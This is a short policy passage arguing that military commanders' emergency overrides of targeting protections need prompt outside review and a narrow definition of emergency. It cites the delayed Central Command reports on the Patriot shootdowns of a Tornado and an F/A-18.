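Later review can discourage unjustified claims of emergency only if it comes soon enough. The second Patriot shootdown happened 11 days after the first, but Central Command took almost 14 months to publish its conclusions on the first, of a Tornado, and more than 20 months to release its report on the second, of an F/A-18. An officer outside the unit should review each emergency release within a day. A commander who repeatedly claims emergencies that the reviewer rejects should lose the power to override protections alone.

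The rule should also define an emergency as an attack on people that is under way or about to begin, not as the risk that a target may get away. Troops taking mortar fire from the hospital roof could then use the emergency release, but the commander who fears the crates will be gone by evening would still need a second approver.
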